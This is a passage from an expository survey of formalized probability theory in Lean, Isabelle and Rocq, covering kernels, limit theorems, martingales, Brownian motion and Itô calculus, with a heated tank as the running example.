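mathlib proves the general form of Bayes' theorem behind this. The posterior has a density with respect to the prior, equal to the density of $\kappa(x)$ relative to the law of the reading, provided that $\kappa(x)$ gives probability zero to every set of readings that has probability zero overall. The Gaussian sensor satisfies this condition. A perfect sensor, which always returns the true temperature, does not, although its posterior kernel still exists and puts all its mass on the reading. Degenne presents the theorem in this general form and doesn't work out the Gaussian case. To get the displayed line from it, one still has to prove that the reading has law $N(20,5)$, identify the abstract density with a quotient of two Gaussian formulas, and complete the square. A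 modeller should search for a ready-made lemma but expect to prove one.

Even with the line proved, one can't substitute 23 for $y$, because the reading is exactly 23 with probability zero and disintegration doesn't determine the posterior kernel on such sets. One solution is to define the kernel by the explicit formula on the right-hand side and prove that it disintegrates the joint law, which mathlib can express with `IsCondKernel`. This kernel has mean 22.4 and variance 0.8 at 23. Another solution is to model the display's rounding. A thermometer that rounds to a tenth of a degree shows 23.0 with probability about 0.7%, so elementary conditioning applies, and the posterior mean is within 0.001 of 22.4.

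### Probabilistic programs

Other developers formalized kernels to define the semantics of programs that draw random numbers and condition on data. Affeldt, Cohen and Saito did this in Rocq, and Hirata, Minamide and Sato did it in Isabelle. Degenne compares both versions with mathlib's kernels. A program with input $x$ and output $y$ denotes a kernel. The central operation of the Rocq work runs a second program with access to both $x$ and $y$ by integrating its kernel over $y$ with respect to the first program's kernel.

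The temperature estimate can be written as a short program that draws $x$ from $N(20,4)$, multiplies the weight of the run by the density of $N(x,1)$ at 23, and returns $x$. The program denotes a measure of total mass about 0.073, and dividing by this mass gives $N(22.4,\,0.8)$. Conditioning on an exact reading is well defined here because the program specifies a particular density function. Markov kernels cannot represent weighted runs, so the semantics uses s-finite kernels. Composing two s-finite kernels gives another s-finite kernel, which is not true in general of σ-finite kernels.

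According to Degenne, neither development covers disintegration or conditional distributions, but Hirata has proved a disintegration theorem for measures in a separate entry of Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs.

### Chains of decisions

A thermostat controlling a tank repeats three steps. The sensor turns the temperature into a reading, the control policy turns the readings so far into a heater setting, and the physics turns the setting and the current temperature into the next temperature. Each step is a Markov kernel. Proving that the tank never overheats requires a single probability space for the whole infinite run, which the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem supplies. Given a kernel from each finite history to the next state, the theorem gives a unique kernel from the initial state to infinite sequences that agrees with them on every finite initial segment. Marion added the theorem to mathlib.

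In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the present one. This property is easy to state for kernels, but in October 2025 mathlib still lacked the lemmas that turn it into conditional independence between the random variables on the space of infinite runs. Degenne says these lemmas are needed before anyone can formalize sequential algorithms such as those in machine learning. Outside mathlib, *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (Coelho, 2026) lists the path measure of a Markov chain among its proved results.

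Isabelle is further along here. Hölzl developed Markov chains and Markov decision processes in the Archive of Formal Proofs, and Schäffeler and Abdulaziz added rewards and verified algorithms that compute good policies. In each state of a Markov decision process, the controller chooses among several distributions for the next state. Hölzl's version requires these distributions to be discrete, so it can model a tank whose temperature is rounded to a grid, but not one with a real-valued temperature and Gaussian disturbances.

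### Limit theorems

Let $X_1,X_2,\dots$ be independent with the same law, mean $c$ and variance $\sigma^2>0$, and let $S_n$ be the sum of the first $n$. The central limit theorem states that the law of

$$\frac{S_n-nc}{\sqrt{n\sigma^2}}$$

converges to $N(0,1)$. Isabelle has had it since the work of Avigad, Hölzl and Serafin (2014), in *A formally verified proof of the Central Limit Theorem*. The current source file, by Avigad and Serafin, in *Theory Central_Limit_Theorem*, is part of Isabelle's distribution and assumes no more than the textbook does.

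Lean took much longer. When Dekker (2023), in *Status of the Central limit theorem*, asked about it on the project's chat server, Degenne called it "one of the most embarrassing gaps in our probability library" and set up a repository to close it. The proof uses the characteristic function $\varphi(t)=E[e^{itX}]$. For $c=0$, the normalised sum has characteristic function

$$\varphi\!\Big(\frac{t}{\sigma\sqrt n}\Big)^{\!n}=\Big(1-\frac{t^2}{2n}+o\big(\tfrac1n\big)\Big)^{\!n}\longrightarrow e^{-t^2/2},$$

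and the limit is the characteristic function of $N(0,1)$. One still has to show that convergence of characteristic functions implies convergence of laws. The contributors did this with Prokhorov's theorem, by which a sequence of laws has a convergent subsequence if no probability escapes to infinity along it. By April 2025 they had a proof that assumed Prokhorov's theorem. Miyahara Kō supplied the missing direction of it in September, with AI-written proofs of the last two lemmas, and on 25 September 2025 the repository's proof no longer contained a `sorry`. Coretto (2026), in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, had to assume a central limit theorem when working with the mathlib of February 2026, but reports that it was in the library by October.

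The central limit theorem doesn't bound the error for any particular $n$, so it can't support a safety bound on its own. The Berry–Esseen theorem gives an error bound of order $1/\sqrt n$ when third moments are finite. *ProbabilityApproximation*, a Lean library separate from mathlib, contains a version whose bound gets smaller in the tails, and a bound for random vectors.

Laws of large numbers, by which averages converge to the mean, are older and more widespread. They are on Wiedijk's list, *Formalizing 100 Theorems*, which reached 100% by November 2026. mathlib has a strong law, in which the average converges with probability 1. The law applies to the average of a function fixed in advance, but statisticians often use it for a function that depends on the data. For example, suppose a calibration table lists finitely many exact readings and is right only on those. If readings have a continuous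 distribution, then with probability 1 any table fixed in advance is right on a fraction of the data that tends to 0, but a table that lists every reading so far is right on all of them. This gap turned up when Coretto formalized a standard proof that maximum-likelihood estimates are asymptotically normal, because the proof applies the law of large numbers at a random point. A uniform law, which controls all parameter values at once, closes the gap. mathlib had none in October 2026, though Causalean, a separate library for causal inference, contained related tools.

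### Bounds at a fixed sample size

Concentration inequalities hold for every $n$, which makes them more useful for safety. A random variable $X$ is sub-Gaussian with constant $\sigma^2$ if $E[e^{uX}]\le e^{u^2\sigma^2/2}$ for all real $u$, the bound that a centred Gaussian attains. For independent $X_i$ of this kind, mathlib has Hoeffding's inequality:

$$P\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n X_i\ge t\Big)\le \exp\!\Big(-\frac{t^2}{2n\sigma^2}\Big).$$

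If the thermometer's error has constant 1, the average of 100 independent readings is at least half a degree too high with probability at most $e^{-12.5}$, about 4 in a million. In a control loop, the noise at one step may depend on earlier states, so the noise terms may not be independent. For this case, mathlib also defines sub-Gaussian relative to a kernel and proves that the constants add when one kernel follows another. Degenne's original definition was too weak for this proof because it guaranteed that the exponentials were integrable only for almost every fixed history, which isn't enough when averaging over histories. In Rocq, a 2025 project led by Affeldt also proved concentration inequalities.

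Sums are only the simplest case. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, a paper first titled *Statistical Learning Theory in Lean 4*, went much further in about 30,000 lines without `sorry` or added axioms. One of their main results concerns a function $f$ of $n$ independent standard Gaussian variables that changes by at most $L$ times the distance between its inputs:

$$P\big(|f(X)-E f(X)|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-t^2/(2L^2)}.$$

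The bound doesn't depend on the dimension $n$. The largest error among $n$ such sensors is a function of this kind with $L=1$, so it differs from its mean by 3 or more with probability at most 2.3%, whether there are ten sensors or ten thousand. The proof uses an inequality that bounds the entropy of $f^2$ by the average squared gradient of $f$, and textbooks skip several of its approximation steps.

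Their other main result, Dudley's theorem, bounds the mean itself, even for a maximum over infinitely many variables, such as the errors at every point of the tank. The bound is an integral over $\varepsilon$ of $\sqrt{\log N(\varepsilon)}$, where $N(\varepsilon)$ is the number of balls of radius $\varepsilon$ needed to cover the index set. If no finite number of balls covers the set, the code sets the logarithm to 0, the same value as when one ball is enough. This doesn't affect the theorem, which assumes that finitely many balls suffice for every $\varepsilon$, but anyone who reuses the definition needs to make the same assumption.

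People designed the proofs and an AI agent wrote most of the code, in about 500 hours of supervised work. Three intermediate statements were wrong, and the agent missed the errors in repeated checks until a person constructed counterexamples. The project was not entirely "from scratch". *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) notes that the project began with some existing Lean code, including parts of that paper's own library and of the central limit theorem repository. The paper's bounds on the error of a learning algorithm are easier to prove and looser than the project's, because they control the whole class of candidate functions rather than those near the best one.

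Very little of this statistical work is in mathlib. According to Coretto, the statistics libraries of 2026 were built on six different versions of Lean. Within a few months, mathlib's developers, one of the outside projects and Coretto had each stated convergence in distribution differently. The StatLean library declares 44 axioms, most of them standard results that its contributors have not yet proved.

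## Random processes in continuous time: martingales and Brownian motion

A Markov chain describes the tank only at separate steps, and the tank could overheat between them. To rule this out, a model needs a temperature $T_t$ for every time $t\ge 0$. Such a family of random variables, one for each time, is a stochastic process. Each outcome $\omega$ fixes the temperature at all times, and this function of time is a path of the process.

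### Filtrations, stopping times and martingales

A filtration represents what an observer knows as time passes. It consists of a σ-algebra $\mathcal F_t$ for each time $t$, with $\mathcal F_s\subseteq\mathcal F_t$ whenever $s\le t$. A process is adapted to the filtration if its value at each time $t$ is $\mathcal F_t$-measurable, meaning that the observer knows the value by time $t$.

A stopping time is a random time $\tau$, possibly infinite, for which the event $\tau\le t$ is in $\mathcal F_t$ for every $t$, so the observer can always tell whether $\tau$ has passed. The lecture notes *An Introduction to Applied Probability and Stochastic Processes* (2026) give the last time that a process hits some level as an example of a random time that is not a stopping time. If the tank's temperature varies continuously, the first time it reaches 80 degrees is a stopping time, and a controller can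 switch off the heater at that moment. The last time it reaches 80 degrees is not a stopping time, because nobody can tell then whether the tank will get that hot again.

An adapted process $M$ is a martingale if every $M_t$ is integrable and, with probability 1,

$$E[M_t\mid\mathcal F_s]=M_s\quad\text{for each } s\le t.$$

A random process $M$ is a martingale if $\mathbb{E}[M_t \mid \mathcal{F}_s] = M_s$ for all times $s \le t$, where $\mathcal{F}_s$ is the information available at time $s$. The best forecast of a future value is then the present value, as with the winnings of someone who bets on a fair coin. For a supermartingale this conditional expectation is at most $M_s$, and for a submartingale it is at least $M_s$. Mathlib's *Martingales* defines all three for any ordered set of times, so the same definitions cover discrete and continuous time.

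### The same law at every time, but different paths

Let $U$ be a random time, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Let $X_t=0$ at all times, and let $Y_t$ be 1 if $t=U$ and 0 otherwise. At any fixed time $t$, the probability that $U=t$ is 0, so $X_t=Y_t$ with probability 1. The same is true for any finite list of times, so the two processes have the same joint laws at finitely many times. But every path of $Y$ reaches 1, and no path of $X$ does. If $X_t$ and $Y_t$ are how many degrees two tanks are above their temperature limit, the second tank is certain to overheat, while the first never does.

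$Y$ is a modification of $X$, which means that $X_t=Y_t$ with probability 1 for each $t$. The two processes would be indistinguishable if, with probability 1, they were equal at all times at once. In Lean the definitions differ only in the order of two quantifiers:

```
∀ t, ∀ᵐ ω ∂P, X t ω = Y t ω     -- Y is a modification of X
∀ᵐ ω ∂P, ∀ t, X t ω = Y t ω     -- X and Y are indistinguishable
```

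In the first line, each time has its own exceptional set of outcomes, of probability zero. There are uncountably many times, and here the exceptional sets together cover every outcome. A safety specification can be read in the same two ways. $Y$ satisfies "at each time, the probability that the tank is over its limit is 0", but it violates the specification that people want, "the probability that the tank is ever over its limit is 0". Testing would not reveal the violation, since a thermometer that takes readings on a schedule fixed in advance misses the spike with probability 1.

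Degenne and colleagues proved in Lean that if two processes have continuous paths with probability 1 and one is a modification of the other, they are indistinguishable. The processes agree at all rational times with probability 1 because there are only countably many rational times, and continuity extends the agreement to all other times.

Without continuous paths, the probability that a process stays below a limit may not exist. The law of a process is a measure on the space of all functions of time, and every event in its σ-algebra depends on at most countably many times. The set of functions that never exceed the limit depends on uncountably many, so it isn't an event. mathlib still assigns it a number, the smallest probability of any event that contains it. For the joint laws of Brownian motion and a limit of 3 for times from 0 to 1, the set of functions that stay within the limit gets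 0.997, and the set of functions that exceed it gets 1. The second number is 1 because any function can be changed to exceed the limit at a time a given event doesn't depend on, so an event that contains all the functions that exceed the limit must contain every function. A modeller who proved only the 0.997 figure could mistake it for a safety guarantee.

### Bounds on a whole path

Doob's maximal inequality bounds the highest point of a path by a mean at the final time. If $X_0,\dots,X_n$ is a non-negative submartingale and $\lambda>0$, then

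$$P\big(\max_{k\le n}X_k\ge\lambda\big)\le\frac{E[X_n]}{\lambda}.$$

For the proof, let $\tau$ be the first step at which the process reaches $\lambda$. Whether $\tau=k$ is known at step $k$, so by the submartingale property the mean of $X_n$ restricted to this event is at least that of $X_k$, which is at least $\lambda P(\tau=k)$. Summing over $k$ gives the result. Markov's inequality gives the same bound for $X_n$ alone, so extending it to the whole run does not weaken it.

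For continuous time, the inequality is applied on finer and finer grids, which requires paths that are at least right-continuous. Without this condition, the inequality can fail. The spike process $Y$ is a martingale under mathlib's definition, because that definition compares two fixed times. Its mean is always 0, so the inequality would imply that it never reaches 1, but it does.

Ying and Degenne (2022), in *A Formalization of Doob's Martingale Convergence Theorems in mathlib*, developed this theory for Lean. Their main theorem says that a submartingale $X_0,X_1,\dots$ converges with probability 1 if the means of $|X_n|$ stay bounded. A sequence that oscillates forever must climb from below some rational number $a$ to above some larger rational number $b$ infinitely often. Doob's upcrossing inequality limits the number $N_n$ of such climbs by step $n$:

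$$(b-a)\,E[N_n]\le E[\max(X_n-a,\,0)].$$

The right-hand side stays bounded, so with probability 1 the number of climbs is finite for every pair of rationals. The disintegration theorem for Markov kernels depends on this convergence result.

Results in continuous time took longer to formalize. Another of Doob's inequalities bounds the mean of $\max_k X_k^p$ by a constant times the mean of $X_n^p$, for $p>1$. Degenne (2025), in *Second phase of the project*, expected to find it in mathlib but discovered in August that nobody had formalized it. In the same discussion, Ying explained that the maximal inequality covered only discrete time because mathlib had no theory of càdlàg paths, which are continuous from the right and have limits from the left. *Stochastic integrals in Lean* (2026), the slides of a project meeting on 30 January, lists Doob's inequalities in continuous time as work in progress.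 Coelho has since added the inequality for $p$-th powers and a convergence theorem for right-continuous martingales to a library outside mathlib.

*Doob's Upcrossing Inequality and Martingale Convergence Theorem* (Keskin, 2024) proves both results in Isabelle, mostly by following the Lean proofs. Keskin's definitions of martingales cover continuous time, but the convergence theorem is for processes indexed by the natural numbers.

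### Martingales that fail to be fair in the end

A gambler bets 1 unit on a fair coin at time 1/2, bets again at times 3/4, 7/8 and so on, doubling the stake after every loss, and stops at the first win. With probability 1 the gambler wins before time 1 and is then 1 unit ahead. The mean winnings have risen from 0 to 1, so the winnings aren't a martingale, although every bet was fair. If a casino ends the game after ten straight losses, the gambler wins 1 unit with probability 1023/1024 and loses 1023 units with probability 1/1024, so the mean is 0.

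The winnings are a local martingale. The Lean project's blueprint, *Formalization of a Brownian motion and of stochastic integrals in Lean*, defines a local martingale using a non-decreasing sequence of stopping times $\tau_n$ that tends to infinity with probability 1. For every $n$, freezing the process at $\tau_n$, and setting it to 0 if $\tau_n=0$, must give a càdlàg martingale. For the gambler, $\tau_n$ is the time of the $n$-th straight loss, or infinity if a win comes first. According to the blueprint, a local martingale is a true martingale when its values at all stopping times up to any fixed $t$ are uniformly integrable, which rules out rare but enormous losses like the gambler's. Modellers need to know the difference because integrals against random noise are in general only local martingales.

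### Building Brownian motion in Lean

Brownian motion is the standard model of continuous noise. Degenne and colleagues define it as a process $B$ whose paths are continuous with probability 1 and whose values at any finite list of times are jointly normal, with mean 0 and covariance $\min(s,t)$ between $B_s$ and $B_t$. Changes over separate intervals are therefore independent, and the variance of each change is the elapsed time. Most of their work went into proving that such a process exists.

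When they began, mathlib had only the one-dimensional normal distribution. They defined a Gaussian measure on a Banach space as one that every continuous linear map to the real numbers turns into a normal distribution. In $n$ dimensions they built one for every covariance matrix, by applying a linear map to $n$ independent standard normal variables. A covariance matrix can't give any combination of the variables a negative variance. The matrix with entries $\min(t_i,t_j)$ satisfies this because $\min(t_i,t_j)$ is the length of the overlap of the intervals $[0,t_i]$ and $[0,t_j]$, so that

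$$\sum_{i,j}a_ia_j\min(t_i,t_j)=\int_0^\infty\Big(\sum_i a_i\mathbf 1_{[0,t_i]}(x)\Big)^2dx\ge 0.$$

Each finite set of times now has a law, and these laws are consistent, because forgetting some of the times in a larger set gives the law for the smaller one. Kolmogorov's extension theorem turns any consistent family into a unique measure on the space of all functions of time. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem can't do this because it builds a run step by step, and continuous time has no next instant. The Lean proof first assigns probabilities to events that depend on finitely many times, then uses compact sets to show that these probabilities extend to countable unions. It lets the set of possible states vary with time, whereas an Isabelle version from 2012 requires the same state space at all times. Peter Pfaffelhuber, a co-author of the paper, has suggested using this generality to take the whole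 history up to time $t$ as the state at time $t$, which gives every process the Markov property.

The new measure has the right joint laws, but a spike leaves those unchanged, so the paths still need work. The Kolmogorov–Chentsov theorem starts from a bound on how much the process moves between two times:

$$E\big[|X_s-X_t|^p\big]\le M|s-t|^q,\qquad q>1.$$

If the $p$-th moment of the increment between times $s$ and $t$ is at most a constant times $|s-t|^q$ with $q>1$, the Kolmogorov–Chentsov theorem gives a modification whose paths are Hölder continuous with any exponent $\beta<(q-1)/p$. This means that over short intervals the paths move by at most a constant times $|s-t|^\beta$. A Brownian increment has fourth moment $3(t-s)^2$, so $p=4$ and $q=2$ allow exponents up to 1/4. The moments of order $2n$ allow exponents up to $(n-1)/(2n)$, and Degenne and colleagues use all of them to reach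 every exponent below 1/2.

The proof uses chaining. It covers an interval of length 1 by grids with spacing $2^{-n}$ and links each point to a nearest point of the next coarser grid. Each grid has about $2^n$ points, and the condition bounds the $p$-th moment of the change along each link by about $M2^{-nq}$. The largest change on that grid therefore has $p$-th moment at most about $M2^{-n(q-1)}$, and these bounds shrink fast enough that their sum over all the grids is finite.

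Chaining also works for a process indexed by a metric space, such as the tank, if $q$ exceeds a number $d$ that acts as the dimension. The argument also requires comparing pairs of nearby points on the coarse grid, and counting all pairs gives a bound of order $\delta^{q-2d}$ for points within $\delta$, which is too weak. A lemma from Michel Talagrand's work on suprema of processes reduces the number of pairs to a multiple of the number of points. It introduces a logarithmic factor but gives essentially $\delta^{q-d}$. The formalizers found that the paper they followed did not cover the case $p<1$, and they added an argument for it.

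The proof constructs the modification by taking limits along a countable dense set of times. For the spike process $Y$, this set does not contain $U$ with probability 1, so the theorem gives the zero process. For Brownian motion, the constructed paths are continuous for every outcome.

Degenne opened the project to volunteers on 13 June, with most of the statements already written, and announced the finished construction on 4 July (*Status of the project*, 2025). Two results still had a `sorry` in the code until October, when their proofs had entered mathlib. Shortly before the July announcement, Degenne asked how anyone could be sure that the formal object was Brownian motion (*If it looks like a duck*, 2025). The contributors answered by proving that any process with continuous paths, independent increments and the law $N(0,t)$ at each time $t$ satisfies their definition. They also proved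 that rescaling a Brownian motion or restarting it at a fixed time gives another one, and that $B_t/t$ tends to 0 as $t \to \infty$.

In December 2025 the authors still listed three facts as future work: that the paths are nowhere differentiable, that $B$ is a martingale, and that $B$ starts afresh at stopping times as well as at fixed times. The last two matter for safety. If $B$ is a martingale, then $e^{uB_t}$ is a non-negative submartingale with mean $e^{u^2t/2}$, and choosing $u=a/t$ in Doob's inequality gives

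$$P\big(\max_{s\le t}B_s\ge a\big)\le e^{-a^2/(2t)}.$$

For $a=3$ and $t=1$ this is 1.1%, while the true probability is 0.27%. The usual proof of the exact formula restarts the process when it first hits $a$. So Lean users then had a continuous Brownian motion, but not the usual tools for bounding its maximum. *A Machine-Checked Itô Calculus for Brownian Motion* (2026) proves that a class of stochastic integrals against $B$ are martingales, the simplest of which is $B$.

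### The Isabelle construction

In *Brownian motion in Isabelle/HOL*, Pardillo Laursen, Foster and Post (2024) set out to build Brownian motion from Markov semigroups, which are families with one kernel for each length of elapsed time. They wanted to verify robot controllers with unreliable sensors and motors. In late 2025, Degenne and colleagues thought the code still looked unfinished. A separate AFP entry, *Kolmogorov Chentsov*, then supplied the continuity theorem for processes indexed by time, using the usual textbook proof on times of the form $k/2^n$.

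The entry that Foster and Pardillo-Laursen published on 26 November 2026 builds on it. As in the Lean project, they start with consistent normal laws at finitely many times, obtain a process from them and replace it by a continuous modification. They then prove that the process starts at 0 and has independent normal increments. Unlike the Lean paper, the entry also covers Brownian motion in any finite number of dimensions, which a model with several independent sources of noise needs. For the one-dimensional process they prove the scaling property, but their abstract doesn't mention the time shift or the behaviour of $B_t/t$.

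They also note that generative AI produced proofs and lemmas. A reader still has to check what the main theorems state, but this is easy because the three properties (starting at 0, continuous paths, and independent normal increments) are the textbook definition of Brownian motion.

Degenne and colleagues mention no construction in Rocq in their survey of related work.

### What has reached mathlib

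Degenne wanted everything to go into mathlib quickly, to avoid "a big pile of results that rots once everybody moved on". From July on, he kept a public list of submissions, *Mathlib PRs* (Degenne, 2025). The first submission, on covering numbers, had to wait because someone else had already submitted similar definitions. In December 2025 the move to mathlib was described as ongoing.

By 2026 mathlib had Gaussian measures, the Kolmogorov condition and, as Coelho reports, a definition of pre-Brownian motion, which has the joint laws of Brownian motion but not necessarily continuous paths. Coelho's library, *formal-mathfin*, still used the BrownianMotion project as a separate package in September 2026. Anyone who needs the continuous process in Lean will probably have to do the same, and to keep that package compatible with each new version of mathlib.

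The project's next goal is Itô's lemma, the chain rule for processes driven by noise. The obstacles appear in the November 2025 status list and the January slides. One is the début theorem, which states that the first time a process enters a measurable set is a stopping time. For a continuous temperature and a closed set such as "80 degrees or more", the proof needs only rational times. For general processes and sets, the event that the process has entered the set by time $t$ is a union over uncountably many times, and its measurability is hard to prove. The slides mark the theorem as "in progress? stalled?".

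The Doob–Meyer theorem was further from completion, with work on it barely started in January. It splits a suitable submartingale into a martingale and an increasing process whose value an observer can predict just beforehand. For $B_t^2$, the increasing part is $t$. In a June talk, Degenne (2026) still described the stochastic integral as ongoing work.

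## Stochastic integrals and stochastic differential equations

Degenne's group is building the stochastic integral in textbook generality and has not finished. Raphael Coelho, an independent researcher, wanted only integrals against Brownian motion, which is a much smaller job. *A Machine-Checked Itô Calculus for Brownian Motion*, from June 2026, describes about 7,900 lines of Lean built on mathlib and the group's BrownianMotion package. They are enough to give a meaning to the tank's equation with noise,

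$$dX_t=-a\,(X_t-m)\,dt+s\,dB_t .$$

Here $X$ is the temperature, $m=T_{\text{room}}+u/k$ is the steady temperature, $a=k/C$ is the rate at which the tank returns to it, and $s$ is the strength of the noise. The equation is shorthand for an integral equation, in which the noise term is $sB_t$ if $s$ is constant. But a draught cools a hot tank more than a lukewarm one, so to model it $s$ must be replaced by a function $\sigma(X_t)$, and the noise term becomes the stochastic integral $\int\sigma(X)\,dB$.

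### Why the ordinary integral fails

To integrate $f$ against a function $g$, one cuts the time interval into steps, multiplies a value of $f$ from each step by the change in $g$ over that step, and adds the products. For continuous $f$, the sum converges as the steps shrink if the total up-and-down movement of $g$ is finite. For Brownian motion, this total is infinite. Over $n$ equal steps of $[0,1]$, its absolute changes add up to $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$ on average, which is about 25 for a thousand steps and about 800 for a million.

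The squares of the changes behave better. If $\Delta=t/n$ is the length of a step, a squared change has mean $\Delta$ and its fourth moment is $3\Delta^2$, so its variance is $3\Delta^2-\Delta^2=2\Delta^2$. The changes are independent, so the variances add:

$$E\Big[\Big(\sum_k (B_{t_{k+1}}-B_{t_k})^2-t\Big)^2\Big]=n\cdot 2\Delta^2=\frac{2t^2}{n}.$$

This holds exactly for every $n$, and Coelho proved it in Lean in this form. For $t=1$ and $n=1000$ the mean-square error is 0.002, so the sum is typically within about 0.045 of 1. The limit $t$ is the quadratic variation of Brownian motion, whereas for a smooth function the same sum tends to 0.

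Because the limit isn't 0, the integral depends on where in each step one samples the integrand. Take $\int_0^T B\,dB$. Some algebra gives, for any sequence of numbers,

$$\sum_k B_{t_k}(B_{t_{k+1}}-B_{t_k})=\tfrac12\Big(B_T^2-B_0^2-\sum_k(B_{t_{k+1}}-B_{t_k})^2\Big),$$

which tends to $\tfrac12(B_T^2-B_0^2-T)$. Sampling at the right end of each step instead changes the minus sign before the sum to a plus, and the limit becomes $\tfrac12(B_T^2-B_0^2+T)$. Ordinary calculus would give $\tfrac12(B_T^2-B_0^2)$. Itô's integral uses the left end, so that the integrand never depends on noise that hasn't happened yet.

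### Building the integral

Coelho starts with simple processes. Such a process has a constant value $\xi_k$ on each interval $(t_k,t_{k+1}]$, where $\xi_k$ is bounded and known at time $t_k$. Its integral is the finite sum $\sum_k\xi_k(B_{t_{k+1}}-B_{t_k})$. To find the mean square of this sum, one multiplies it out. In a cross term, the later change in $B$ has mean 0 and is independent of the other three factors, so the cross terms vanish and

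$$E\Big[\Big(\int_0^T\varphi\,dB\Big)^2\Big]=E\int_0^T\varphi_s^2\,ds .$$

This is the Itô isometry. The left side is the squared length of the integral in the space of square-integrable random variables, and the right side is the squared length of $\varphi$ in a space of integrands that Coelho calls $H_T$. The elements of $H_T$ are square-integrable functions of time and outcome that are predictable, which roughly means that an observer knows their value at time $t$ just before $t$.

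The simple processes are dense in $H_T$, so every integrand is a limit of simple processes. Since $H_T$ is a Hilbert space, it is enough to show that any $\psi$ in $H_T$ orthogonal to every simple process is 0. If $A$ is an event known at time $s$, then the process that equals 1 on $(s,t]\times A$ and 0 elsewhere is simple, so $\psi$ has integral 0 over $(s,t]\times A$. These sets generate the predictable sets, so by Dynkin's $\pi$-$\lambda$ theorem $\psi$ has integral 0 over every predictable set, and therefore $\psi=0$.

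The integral then extends almost automatically from simple processes to their limits. If simple processes $\varphi_n$ converge to $\varphi$, the isometry implies that their integrals also converge, and the integral of $\varphi$ is defined as the limit. mathlib already had this extension for general length-preserving maps. Coelho's one unusual choice was to restrict the measure to predictable sets before forming $H_T$. Limits in $H_T$ are then predictable without a separate proof, which saved work in every later convergence argument.

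As a check, the isometry gives $\int_0^T B\,dB$ a mean square of $\int_0^T s\,ds=T^2/2$. The formula $\tfrac12(B_T^2-T)$ gives the same value, since its mean square is $\tfrac14\operatorname{Var}(B_T^2)=2T^2/4=T^2/2$.

So far the integral is a single random variable for a fixed end time $T$. Coelho proved that the integral up to an earlier time $t$ equals the conditional expectation of the whole integral given what is known at time $t$, which makes it a martingale. But each of these random variables is determined only up to an event of probability zero, so the paths could still be discontinuous. The remaining step uses a maximal inequality from the BrownianMotion package to bound the largest gap over all times between the integral of $\varphi$ and the integrals of its simple approximations. The integrals of a suitable subsequence of approximations therefore converge uniformly in time with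 probability 1. These integrals have continuous paths, so the limit does too.

The continuous version is a limit that exists only outside an event of probability zero, so Coelho had to add all events of probability zero to the filtration to make the process adapted again. The integrals on $[0,1]$, $[0,2]$ and so on agree where they overlap, and gluing them together gives a continuous local martingale for all $t\ge 0$.

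### Itô's formula

The ordinary chain rule fails for the same reason as the ordinary integral. Itô's formula adds a second-order term:

$$f(B_T)-f(B_0)=\int_0^T f'(B_s)\,dB_s+\frac12\int_0^T f''(B_s)\,ds .$$

The June version assumes that $f$ has three derivatives everywhere, all bounded. The proof applies Taylor's theorem to each of $n$ small steps. The first-order terms add up to an Itô sum. The second-order terms add up to a sum of squared changes weighted by $f''$, which converges because squared changes behave like elapsed time. If $|f'''|\le C$, each remainder is at most $C|\Delta B|^3$ in absolute value, where $\Delta B$ is the change in $B$ over that step. Since $\Delta B$ has sixth moment $15(T/n)^3$, the mean square of the sum of the remainders is at most $15C^2T^3/n$.

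The cosine satisfies these hypotheses. Taking means removes the stochastic integral and leaves $E[\cos B_T]=1-\tfrac12\int_0^T E[\cos B_s]\,ds$, so $E[\cos B_T]=e^{-T/2}$. The textbook's first example, $f(x)=x^2$, does not satisfy them, because $f'(x)=2x$ is unbounded. The formula would give the identity for $\int B\,dB$ directly in that case, but Coelho had to prove it separately, by the algebra above. The hypotheses also exclude exponentials and all other polynomials of degree two or more.

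The June theorem, as printed in Lean, has another weakness. It states that the formula holds with $\int g\,dB$ as its first term for some $g$ in $H_T$, but not that $g$ is $f'(B)$. The proof constructs $g$ from $f'(B)$, but anyone who applies the theorem gets only the statement. By the martingale representation theorem, which Coelho proved later, every square-integrable random variable that depends only on the path of $B$ up to $T$ equals its mean plus $\int\varphi\,dB$ for a unique $\varphi$. So a suitable $g$ exists as soon as the two sides of the formula have the same mean. In the November 2026 account of the library, Coelho corrected the description of $\int B\,dB$ because the theorem about that integral doesn't identify its integrand as $B$ either.

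The code now belongs to a larger library, MathFin, which Lean users install as `formal-mathfin`. Its November release has much better versions of the formula. One allows derivatives that grow as fast as $e^{\lambda|x|}$, which covers $x^2$, and names the integrand. The most useful for a modeller concerns a process $X$ that starts at a fixed number $x_0$ and has drift $b_s$ and noise strength $\sigma_s$, both adapted and continuous but not necessarily bounded. For every $f$ with two continuous derivatives, with probability 1 and for all $t\le T$ at once,

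$$f(X_t)=f(x_0)+\int_0^t\Big(f'(X_s)b_s+\tfrac12 f''(X_s)\sigma_s^2\Big)ds+\int_0^t f'(X_s)\sigma_s\,dB_s .$$

Localization removes the growth conditions: one stops the process when it leaves a bounded interval, applies the bounded case, and lets the interval grow. The result still covers only one Brownian motion. Modelling two tanks with independent draughts requires the two-dimensional formula, which is not proved in MathFin, though MathFin does have the product rule for two processes driven by the same noise.

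### Equations

A solution of $dX=b(X)\,dt+\sigma(X)\,dB$ is a process that the following operation, the Picard map, leaves unchanged:

$$\Phi(X)_t=x_0+\int_0^t b(X_s)\,ds+\int_0^t\sigma(X_s)\,dB_s .$$

MathFin's theorem assumes that $b$ and $\sigma$ are Lipschitz, which means $|b(x)-b(y)|\le L_b|x-y|$ for all $x$ and $y$, and likewise for $\sigma$ with constant $L_\sigma$. It concludes that on every interval $[0,T]$ the Picard map has exactly one fixed point in the space of predictable square-integrable processes.

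If $TL_b+\sqrt T L_\sigma<1$, each application of $\Phi$ shrinks the distance between any two processes by at least a fixed factor, so repeated application converges to the fixed point. For a tank with $a=0.1$ per hour and constant noise, this condition holds for any run shorter than 10 hours. For longer runs, one applies $\Phi$ several times, since $n$ applications multiply the distance between two processes by at most $(aT)^n/n!$. For a 48-hour run, this bound first drops below 1 at $n=11$.

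The tank's linear equation meets the hypotheses. With a thermostat that switches the heater on at 60 degrees, the equation does not meet them, because the drift jumps there. It also fails them if the tank loses heat by radiation, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. A modeller could change the fourth-power term outside a plausible range of temperatures so that the equation meets the hypotheses, then prove that the temperature stays in that range.

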